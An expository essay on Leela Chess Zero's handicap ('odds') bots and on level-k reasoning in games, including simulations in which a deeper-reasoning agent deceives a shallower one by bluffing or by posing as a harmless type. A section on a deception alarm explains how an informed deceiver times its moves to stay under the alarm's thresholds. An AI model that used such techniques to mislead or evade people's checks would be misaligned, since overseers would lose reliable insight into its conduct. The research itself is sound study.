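On 29 November 2025, 19 players met at a chess club in Jerusalem to play the bots for prize money. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem*, 17 of them played a total of 31 games at rook odds. Their ratings ranged from 1900 (a good club player) to 2463 (an international master, the title below grandmaster). Each player had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds per move. The engine played at blitz speed (only a few minutes per side), with up to 12 games running at once on one graphics card.

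The engine won 18 games, drew 8 and lost 5. It scored 71 per cent against opponents with an average rating of 2166, which corresponds to a rating of 2321. If the games are treated as independent, the range due to chance alone is about 2220 to 2460. The 2321 estimate may also be too low, because 12 of the 17 players were between 12 and 23 years old, and young players are often better than their ratings.

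Early draws also distort the figure. The bot is set to assume that the human is strong enough to score 50 per cent at the given handicap, so if the opening goes badly, it often lets the human draw by repeating moves. Weaker players tend to accept the draw while stronger players play on, so the engine's rating was higher against titled players, at 2417. A draw also doesn't show that the human could have held the position in a longer game.

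All five human winners scored at least 97 per cent on Lichess's accuracy measure, while some players lost with 90 to 92 per cent. This suggests that even an extra rook leaves little room for error. But Lichess calculates accuracy from how much each move reduces a player's winning chances, so anyone who starts with a winning position and keeps it will score highly.

### What thinking time is worth

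The engine moves quickly however long the human thinks, so games at different speeds show how much the human gains from extra time. In blitz games at rook odds against players in the world's top 50, who mostly had three minutes plus two seconds per move, the engine performed at a rating of 2909. That is 588 points higher than in the slower Jerusalem games. The Leela Chess Zero project concludes that people play about 600 points better in long games, compared with the usual estimate of 500.

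Another estimate gives a similar result. In a game of 60 moves, the blitz limit gives the human 5 minutes and the Jerusalem limit gives two hours, 24 times as long. Kaufman (2025), in *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!*, estimated that tripling a player's time is worth roughly 200 points. Multiplying it by 24 is slightly less than tripling it three times, so it should be worth about 580 points.

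However, the two sets of games involved different people, and the engine's rating rises with the strength of its opponents. If we use its rating of 2417 against titled players in Jerusalem, the gap shrinks to about 490 points. So we can't conclude from these games that a handicap makes thinking time more valuable than usual.

Extra time adds depth only slowly. A player who considers six moves in every position needs six times as long to look one ply further, so 24 times as much time adds fewer than two plies. Much of the benefit of a slow game probably comes from having time to check for simple oversights.

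The table shows the engine's results at knight and rook odds:

| Handicap | Human side | Human's time | Engine won | Drawn | Engine lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Hikaru Nakamura | 3 min + 2 s per move | 13 | 2 | 1 |
| Knight | Aleksandr Lenderman | 15 min + 10 s | 14 | 2 | 2 |
| Knight | Joel Benjamin | 60 min + 30 s | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Rook | Nakamura | 3 min + 2 s | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| Rook | Players in the world's top 50 | mostly 3 min + 2 s | 39 | 11 | 9 |
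| Rook | 17 players in Jerusalem | 90 min + 30 s | 18 | 8 | 5 |

Nakamura is one of the best blitz players in the world. Kaufman thinks Nakamura's knight-odds result makes the engine look slightly better than it is, because Nakamura resigned some games early instead of fighting for a draw. Kaufman (2025) reported in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* that Nakamura was surprised to lose at rook odds as well.

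Benjamin, who had worked for IBM on Deep Blue's 1997 match, played Leela in January 2025. Naphth (2025), in *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin*, says the engine was limited to 20,000 positions per move, which it searches almost instantly. An outside account, VnExpress's *Siêu máy chấp mã, thua Đại kiện tướng cờ vua*, reports that Benjamin won the first two games by reaching closed positions, in which locked pawns leave the pieces little room. He lost the fifth after a miscalculation. In the sixth and seventh he was ahead in material but repeated moves for a draw to protect his match lead. He nearly won the last game, and a forum thread, *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*, calls the engine's draw from a losing endgame a miracle.

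### A queen for a knight

In a larger handicap, the engine plays without its queen and the human without a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a public challenge at these odds, in which Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player to score more than half the points in 30 consecutive blitz games. With three minutes per game, the engine scored over 86 per cent in the first 300 games, so he allowed an extra second per move.

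Several grandmasters still failed to beat the bot. The only winner was Jeffery Xiong, a grandmaster rated over 2700 in blitz, who won 20–14 overall after losing more games than he won on his first day. The runner-up, the international master Felix Xie, lost 25–32. Xiong said that playing many one-minute games against the queen-odds bot beforehand had helped.

The chess programmer Christopher Whittington objected that blitz proves little, because players easily overlook simple things at that speed, and asked for games of 30 minutes or an hour. Kaufman (2026), in *Queen for Knight challenge*, replied that few titled players would play such long games for modest prizes, and that cheating is harder to detect in them. He also expected the bot's rating to be several hundred points lower in long games. A much weaker player than Xiong might therefore also win with a queen for a knight, given enough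 time.

### Training against imitations of people

A chess engine much stronger than its human opponent can still lose if it starts with a large handicap. In *When do brains beat brawn in chess*, an amateur won nine of ten games against Stockfish, which started without its queen. But Kaufman says that players below FIDE master, a title that requires a 2300 rating, generally can't win a blitz match against Leela's queen-odds bot.

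Stockfish, like other minimax programs, has no particular reason to set traps, even at queen odds, where nearly every line loses against correct replies. Leela's developers first used a setting called *contempt*, which treats the opponent as weaker, but it worked poorly with large handicaps. According to Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge*, the network sometimes played as if its missing bishops were still on the board.

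The developers then retrained the network on games in which Leela started without a piece against an engine that imitates strong human players. In *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games*, Marcogio9 (2024) cited the unofficial result against Lenderman as evidence that this works. Komodo Dragon, the best earlier engine at knight odds and that speed, had won 3 games, drawn 8 and lost 10 in three matches against grandmasters. VnExpress reports that Leela lost 7–3 to David Navara in March 2024 with its ordinary network and beat Awonder Liang 9½–4½ with the new one. The opponents differed, so these two matches don't isolate the effect of the training.

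The imitators are networks trained on human games. Kaufman says in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* that each odds network learned from 100,000 to 500,000 games. Kolby McGowan, who generated many of them, explains in the same discussion that the two sides never swap colours. The network therefore learns strong play for one colour and human play for the other, and the search can look for moves whose refutation people often miss.

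### Search-contempt and its node limit

Even with such a network, a long search can spoil the trick. Leela makes a fixed number of *visits* before each move. On each visit, the search follows one line until it reaches a new position, or *node*, which the network evaluates. At every position on the way, it picks the move with the largest value of

Q + c P √N / (1 + n).

Q is the move's average evaluation so far for the player whose turn it is, P is the probability the network gives the move, n is the number of visits to that move, N is the number of visits to all moves in the position, and c is a constant. The second term favours moves with a high P but few visits. As visits accumulate, the search concentrates on the best moves it has found for both sides. If it finds the refutation of a trap, it evaluates the trap as if the human will find the refutation too.

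Joshi (2025), in *Search-contempt*, changed how the search treats the human's replies:

1. Where the engine is to move, the search always uses the formula.
2. Where the human is to move, it uses the formula only until that position has had a set number of visits, the *node limit*.
3. It then freezes the share of visits that each human reply has received.
4. On every later visit, it draws the human's reply at random according to these shares, however good or bad the replies turn out to be.

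Suppose the limit is 10 and the engine is considering a trap. In the first 10 visits, the search tries the reply that falls into the trap 7 times and the correct defence 3 times. Falling into the trap is worth +1 to the engine, and the defence −0.5. After thousands of visits, ordinary search has given almost all of them to the defence, so it values the trap at about −0.5. Search-contempt keeps the 7-to-3 split, so it values the trap at about 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−0.5) = 0.55. If a quiet move is worth −0.3, the engine plays the quiet move with ordinary search and sets the trap with search-contempt.

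Joshi tested both methods at queen odds against one fixed opponent. The table shows how often the engine won:

| Nodes searched per move | Ordinary search | Search-contempt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

With ordinary search, the engine did worse at 20,000 nodes than at 800, because the longer search also predicted better replies from the opponent. Joshi puts the best limit for ordinary search at about 800 nodes for queen odds, 10,000 for rook odds and 20,000 for knight odds. With search-contempt, the extra nodes improve the engine's own moves but not the replies it predicts. An opponent that looks further ahead may therefore be less of a threat to a limited agent unless it also accounts for the agent's limits.

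The bots began using search-contempt in February 2025, after the Benjamin match, and Joshi reports that they gained about 150 rating points against people online.

As with counter-strategies in poker, the engine takes a risk by relying on a model of its opponent. In one of Joshi's examples from ordinary chess, with a node limit of 5, the engine rejected a rook move that kept the game level and pushed a pawn instead, because a brief search rated the result as slightly favourable. On a scale from −1 to +1, the true value was −0.82. Like Friedel in his lost endgame, an engine that starts a queen down has little to lose by such gambles. McGowan says that a later version uses some of its visits for ordinary search, which prevents most of these blunders, but that a long enough search still refutes the engine's own tricks.

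### Exchanging pieces

The amateur who beat Stockfish avoided risks and exchanged pieces at every opportunity. Exchanges increase the human's relative advantage. Kaufman compares being behind 9 to 8 with being behind 5 to 4. If each side loses 4 points of material, the human's one-point lead grows from an eighth of the engine's remaining material to a quarter.

Exchanges also reduce how much the human has to calculate, because they usually leave fewer legal moves, which is also why they help programs search deeper. With 35 legal moves in each position, there are about 1.5 million lines of four plies. With 10, there are a million lines of six plies. People don't examine every line, but exchanges still save them effort and leave the engine fewer ways to set traps. The human may eventually reach an ending that needs almost no search. With king and rook against king, for example, a standard beginner's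 method always forces checkmate, much as Bouton's rule always wins at Nim.

The humans simplified into a winning endgame in all five games they won in Jerusalem. The bots make this difficult by avoiding exchanges, even when this worsens their position. In the queen-for-knight challenge, the engine often aimed for closed positions where the human could make progress only by giving back material. Players then often failed to win endgames where they were still a piece ahead. Beating the engine took more than 70 moves on average, which is a long time to avoid mistakes in a blitz game.

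Closed positions can also protect the human, as they did in Benjamin's first two games. In the forum thread that Kaufman started about Nakamura's rook-odds match, the amateur Pablo Restrepo posted three blitz draws at the same odds. In two of them, he locked the pawns and then mostly moved his king back and forth between two squares, once until move 125. He chose which games to post, but they show that a very simple policy can sometimes hold off a superhuman engine, even if it earned him only a draw from a position he should have been able to win.

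Human players can also allow for their own future mistakes. Cohen, in *How To Use AI To Get Better At Chess*, recommends the move that gives the odds bot the lowest chances by its own evaluation. Even a player who calculates carefully now will find the right tactics later only some of the time, so a slightly weaker move that leads to a simpler game may win more often.

A player who can face the same bot repeatedly can also take the riskier approach of learning its weaknesses and choosing an opening that exploits them. *Beating Leela Knight Odds With A Gambit By Paul Morphy* describes how one player did this against the knight-odds bot, a fixed opponent, and beat it with a sharp old opening line.

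### How much of a head start is enough

The Leela Chess Zero project estimates that, in a long game against its engine, a player needs a rating of about 2400 to score 50 per cent at rook odds and about 2600 at knight odds. With half the starting time, both figures rise by about 100. These estimates are rough. The project had earlier valued the rook at 1.6 points more than the knight and each point at about 70 rating points, which implies a gap of about 110 rating points between the two handicaps instead of 200.

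Nearly all of these figures come from people who work on the bots. The games are public, so anyone can check the results, but the ratings also depend on who chose to play online. Some strong players give up after a few losses, while others keep playing until they learn how to win. The top-50 players had scored only 4 per cent at knight odds before Nakamura's match, but one strong grandmaster won several games after more than a hundred attempts.

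The results still show that a player can start with a winning position and usually lose to a better planner. A large enough head start protects the human, since almost anyone who knows the rules well could beat an engine that had only a king and three pawns. Between these extremes, the outcome depends on how often the human makes mistakes. Graham Laight, another participant in the queen-for-knight thread, pointed out that the engine can't win or even draw unless the human makes an error. Its extra lookahead matters only because it helps the engine create positions where errors are likely.

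Chess makes the size of a head start unusually clear, because both players can see every piece and the rules don't let the engine bring in new ones. The human also knows that exchanging pieces usually helps. But someone with more money or land than a rival may not know which simplifications would preserve the advantage, and the rival may have unforeseen options. On the other hand, the engine practised on hundreds of thousands of games against imitations of people, which few rivals outside games could do. The person with more resources might also be able to get help, or use those resources to restrict the rival. So nobody can convert the ratings into an amount of money or land that would offset the same difference in planning ability.

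## Players who model each other: deception by the deeper reasoner and its detection

Leela's odds networks learned from practice games which replies people tend to miss. An opponent can also predict the agent by reconstructing how it reasons, and then choose moves that mislead it. In this section, depth means levels of mutual modelling, where a level-k player plays a best response to an opponent it assumes is at level k − 1. *Level-k Thinking in the Extensive Form* (2023) explains that in the related *cognitive hierarchy* model, a level-k player assigns some probability to its opponent being at each level below k.

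### Why a player can't model someone deeper

A level-1 player's model contains only level-0 opponents. If the model also contained a level-2 opponent, it would have to include that opponent's model of the level-1 player, which would contain the level-2 opponent again, and so on without end. The player can avoid this regress by assuming that the opponent has a simpler picture of it. But that makes it a level-3 player, and a level-4 opponent has the same advantage over it.

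This limit matters only to players who choose their moves by predicting their opponent's, not to someone who plays matching pennies by tossing a fair coin.

Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026), in *ℵ-IPOMDP*, simulated players who do rely on such predictions. An IPOMDP, or interactive partially observable Markov decision process, is a standard model of players with beliefs about each other. Each player keeps a list of *types* that the other might be. A type combines what the other player wants and knows with what it believes, which can include beliefs about the first player. After every move, the player updates its list:

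new probability of a type ∝ old probability × probability that this type would make that move.

This rule only shifts probability among the types on the list. If the real opponent isn't on it, the player attributes the opponent's moves to whichever listed type fits them best, and may become almost certain that the opponent is that type. Alon and colleagues start counting levels at −1, so the level numbers used below are one higher than theirs.

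### A bluff that lasts twelve rounds

In the zero-sum game, chance picks one of two payoff tables, which the players use for 12 rounds. The row player may know which table applies, but the column player doesn't. Each player sees the other's moves but learns the payoffs only at the end. The numbers in the tables are the amounts the column player pays the row player.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
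| Table 1, top row | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Table 1, bottom row | 4 | 0 | −2 |
| Table 2, top row | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| Table 2, bottom row | 0 | 4 | 2 |

A level-0 row player assumes that the column player picks at random. If it knows that table 1 applies, it expects an average of 2 from the top row and 2/3 from the bottom row, so it plays top. In table 2, it plays bottom. A level-1 column player knows this, so when it sees top, it infers table 1 and picks the middle column. When it sees bottom, it infers table 2 and picks left. It loses nothing in either case.

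A level-2 row player can exploit this inference by playing bottom in table 1. Suppose the column player starts with equal probabilities for three types: a row player who knows that table 1 applies, one who knows that table 2 applies, and one who knows neither and plays both rows equally often. The game then goes like this:

| Round | Row player's move | Column player's belief before the round | Column player's move | Row player receives |
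|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | bottom | one third for each type | right | −2 |
| 2 | bottom | two thirds "knows it is table 2" | left | 4 |
| 3 | bottom | four fifths "knows it is table 2" | left | 4 |
| 4 to 12 | bottom | at least eight ninths "knows it is table 2" | left | 4 each time |

The row player loses 2 in the first round and wins 4 in each of the other eleven, an average of 3.5 per round. The column player loses the same amount, so the gap between them is 7 per round, which matches the average gap in the simulations.

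The column player would have lost less by ignoring the row player's moves. By choosing the right-hand column, it never loses more than 2, whichever table applies and whatever the row player does. The level-1 player loses 3.5 because it draws conclusions from moves its opponent chose in order to mislead it.

A level-3 column player expects the bluff. It takes a bottom move as a sign of table 1, picks right, and wins 2 per round. The level-2 row player has no model of an opponent who sees through the bluff, so it attributes the unexpected moves to random error and keeps bluffing.

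### Posing as a sender who can't be influenced

Alon and colleagues' other game is a repeated ultimatum game, in which the players' interests partly coincide. In each of 12 rounds, a sender receives 1 unit of money and offers the receiver a share of it, in steps of 0.1. If the receiver accepts, they divide the money as proposed; otherwise, both get nothing.

The level-1 receiver knows three types of level-0 sender. A random sender makes all eleven possible offers equally often. The other two are threshold senders: one values only what it keeps above 0.1, the other only what it keeps above 0.5. Both open with a very low offer and raise it after a rejection. The receiver therefore rejects a threshold sender's early offers to push later ones up. Rejecting a random sender's offer doesn't raise later ones, so the receiver accepts any offer from a random sender.

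A level-2 sender wants the receiver to accept every offer, so it poses as a random sender by opening with a fairly high offer. If each kind of threshold sender would open with 0.6 only once in a thousand games, and a random sender once in eleven, then a receiver that began with equal probabilities for the three types becomes 98 per cent sure that the sender is random. The sender then cuts its offers sharply. A random sender is as likely to make a low offer as a high one, so no sequence of offers rules it out. In the simulations, the receiver considered the random type the most likely through all 12 rounds.

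The deception works only if the receiver's list includes a type worth imitating. Alon and colleagues argue that a deceiver can imitate any type the receiver treats better than the deceiver's own, so the random type isn't essential.

### An alarm for opponents outside the model

A level-1 receiver can't work out what the deceiver is doing, but it can notice that none of its models predicts what is happening. Alon and colleagues gave it an alarm based on two tests. For each type on its list, the receiver simulates 200 sequences of offers and the rewards it would have earned from them. It also compresses each sequence with gzip, a common file-compression program, which shortens repetitive sequences more than varied ones. A type that has passed so far remains on the list after a round only if

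q(δ) ≤ c ≤ q(1 − δ) and r(ω) ≤ R ≤ r(1 − ω).

Here c is the compression ratio of the actual offers, and R is the receiver's total reward so far. The bounds q and r are percentiles of the simulated compression ratios and rewards. With δ = 0.1, for example, the type fails if c is among the lowest or highest tenth of the simulated ratios. Larger values of δ and ω make the tests stricter. A type that fails once never returns to the list. When no type is left, the receiver rejects every remaining offer.

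The reward test forces a disguised sender to be more generous. A random sender would give the receiver about 6 units over 12 rounds. With ω = 0.1, a normal approximation puts the lower bound at about 4.6 units, so a deceiver must give roughly that much to avoid triggering the alarm until the end. The compression test stops the deceiver from repeating the same low offer.

Rejecting everything hurts the receiver too, but it works as a threat because the deeper player can simulate the receiver and foresee the rejections, much as a driver in Chicken can see that the other car has no steering wheel. The next table shows the receiver's average reward per round. Alon and colleagues tested each of 25 combinations of δ and ω at least 20 times.

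| Sender | Without the alarm | With the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.5 | about 0.4 at the loosest settings, less at stricter ones |
| Deceiver with threshold 0.1 | 0.1 | about 0.2 at the best settings |
| Deceiver with threshold 0.5 | 0.1 | above 0.1 only at the loosest settings |

The alarm also narrowed the gap between the players' earnings. With δ = 0.1 and ω = 0.3, the ratio of the sender's total to the receiver's fell by more than 40 per cent, though partly because the high-threshold deceiver soon set off the alarm, after which neither player earned anything.

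### False alarms and informed deceivers

The receiver does worse with the alarm when the sender really is random, because the tests often reject a random sender by mistake. With ω = 0.1, a random sender fails the reward test nearly one time in five in the first round, and with ω = 0.3 it fails more than half the time. The receiver repeats the tests every round and never readmits a type it has rejected, so the chance of a false alarm grows as the game goes on. Over a whole game, Alon and colleagues found a false-alarm rate just under 50 per cent at the loosest settings and close to 100 per cent at the strictest. These alarms bring the receiver no benefit, because a random sender doesn't change its offers in response to the threat.

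By these figures, the alarm improves the receiver's result by at most about 0.1 per round against a deceiver and worsens it by at least 0.1 against a random sender. The alarm therefore helps overall only if the receiver meets deceivers at least as often as random senders.

A deceiver who knows the rule can predict exactly when the alarm will go off. In the simulations, the low-threshold sender varied its offers to keep the receiver's total within bounds for as long as this was profitable, then made an offer that ended the game. With δ and ω both at 0.3, it made that offer after six rounds. Because the receiver runs its tests after each round, it also can't punish a low offer in the last round.

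In the zero-sum game, Alon and colleagues gave the alarm to the level-2 row player, whose bluff the level-3 column player had seen through. The alarm compares how often the column player makes each move with how often the row player's model predicts it. In table 1, the row player expects left but keeps seeing right, so it stops trusting its model and plays top, the row with the best worst case, which guarantees it at least 0. The column player's best reply is the middle column, which gives both players 0. Before the switch, the row player had been losing 2 per round.

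The same alarm would not protect the level-1 column player from the bluff in table 1. A row player who always plays bottom acts exactly as an honest one would in table 2, and the payoffs that would reveal the difference stay hidden until the end.

The alarm can't distinguish a deeper opponent from one who makes mistakes or whose preferences the receiver has misjudged. It even goes off when an opponent is unexpectedly generous. Alon and colleagues suggest that an oversensitive alarm might help explain paranoid thinking in people.

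Instead of using an alarm, the shallower player could try to reason one level deeper, but the computation required grows quickly with each level. According to *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences*, a player at level k who considers M types of opponent must solve Mᵏ planning problems, which is 27 for three types at level 3 and 243 at level 5.

The benefits of extra depth may also level off. In that paper's simulated trading game, a level-1 buyer deceived the seller, and a level-2 seller responded with such cautious prices that a level-3 buyer had little room for further deception. The survey *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017) describes similar results by de Weerd and colleagues, who found no significant benefit beyond level 2 in repeated rock-paper-scissors and negotiation.

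### How deeply people reason

Experimenters infer people's levels of reasoning from games in which each level leads to a different choice. In Ayala Arad and Ariel Rubinstein's 11–20 game, as described in *General Social Agents* (2025), two players each ask for between 11 and 20 shekels and receive what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other gets 20 more. A level-0 player, who ignores the other, asks for 20, a level-1 player for 19, a level-2 player for 18, and so on. *On the Effect of Bounded Rationality in Mixed Duopoly Markets* (2024) reports that 84 per cent of Arad and Rubinstein's subjects made choices corresponding to levels 0 to 3.

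In the *beauty contest*, players choose numbers from 0 to 100, and the number closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If level-0 players average 50, a level-1 player chooses about 33 and a level-2 player about 22. Rosemarie Nagel found in 1995 that people's choices clustered around one or two steps of this reasoning. The 2017 survey cites an estimate by Colin Camerer and colleagues that people reason 1.5 levels deep on average across many games.

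A person's reasoning level in one game is a poor guide to their level in another. *Revisiting the Intra-Team Communication Method to Elicit Level-k Reasoning in Beauty Contests* (2026) found essentially no correlation between levels inferred from choices in the beauty contest and in the 11–20 game. The messages subjects wrote to teammates showed some consistency, so part of the problem may be that choices alone reveal too little. Gill and Rosokha (2026), in *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games*, classified many subjects in the repeated prisoner's dilemma as level 1 or 2, and found that subjects with more experience or higher cognitive ability tended to reason at higher levels.

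Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau (2014), in *The Social Bayesian Brain*, tested whether people can exploit shallower opponents and resist deeper ones. They analysed data from 26 people who played a form of matching pennies against four programs, for 60 rounds each. One program chose the same option 65 per cent of the time. A level-0 program tracked how often the person chose each option, a level-1 program modelled the person as level 0, and a level-2 program allowed for the person being either level 0 or level 1. Each person played all four programs twice, once in what looked like hide-and-seek against other people and once in what looked like a choice between slot machines.

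When people thought they were playing each other, they broke even with the level-2 program and beat all the others. Over 60 rounds, they won an average of 1.79 more than they lost. In the slot-machine version, they lost to the level-1 and level-2 programs, broke even with level 0, and finished an average of 1.28 rounds behind. The programs were the same in both versions, so the difference came from how people approached the task.

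These margins are small, but they suggest that people can exploit a shallower opponent if they realise that it is reacting to them. People who don't realise this may do worse than a player who chooses at random, who would have broken even against all four programs.

### Language models as players

Language models can reason much deeper than people usually do when told the opponent's level. Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen 3.6 27B, Gemma 4 31B and DeepSeek v4 Pro against opponents at levels 0 to 9. They changed the rules of familiar games so the models couldn't rely on published answers. In their version of the 11–20 game, players ask for between 50 and 70 and get a bonus of 24 for asking for exactly two less than the other player. The right answer therefore falls by 2 with each level.

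In one condition, the models received a description of the opponent's level. In the other, they could see only 30 of its past moves. The table shows how often they chose exactly the right action, as a range across the four models:

| Game | Told the opponent's level | Shown 30 past moves |
|---|---|---|
| Modified 11–20 game | 49–91% | 81–91% |
| Five-player ring version of the 11–20 game | 41–87% | 55–66% |
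| Auction in which losers also pay their bids | 54–93% | 10–18% |
| Demanding shares of a fixed sum | 49–88% | 1–3% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest score in every game when told its opponent's level. It computed each best response correctly but stopped one step too early against deeper opponents. In the auction, most errors made when working from past moves were also only one level off. The figures in the last column are for the most consistent opponents, and the models did worse when the past moves were more random.

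A model can also reason too deeply for the people it faces. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) cites an experiment in which leading models guessed about 18 in the beauty contest, while people guessed about 37. The best guess against people who average 37 is about 25.

Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026) tested whether deeper opponents exploit language models in *Beyond Successful Play*, using the same kind of programs as Devaine and colleagues. Each model played 20 matches of 50 rounds per condition, gaining a point for each round it won and losing a point for each round it lost. Against the level-2 program, Qwen2.5-7B lost 13.5 points per match as the seeker, who wins when the choices match, and 14.4 as the hider. It won about 36 per cent of rounds, whereas random play would win half. Qwen2.5-72B, which is ten times larger, did no better. Gemma 4, with its reasoning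 mode on, lost only 1.8 points per match as the hider, which is within the range of chance.

Training Qwen2.5-7B on recorded games labelled with the best action nearly eliminated its losses. It then won 2.3 points per match as the seeker and lost 1.2 as the hider. Against a new opponent, the stronger language model GPT-5.4, it won 1.9 points per match as the seeker but lost 14.7 as the hider, so how well the training carried over depended on the role.

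GPT-5.4 had trouble estimating its opponents' beliefs. On 54 decisions from recorded games, it chose the better action 66.7 per cent of the time when it had to estimate the opponent's belief about its next move, and 96.3 per cent of the time when Xie and colleagues gave it the correct belief.
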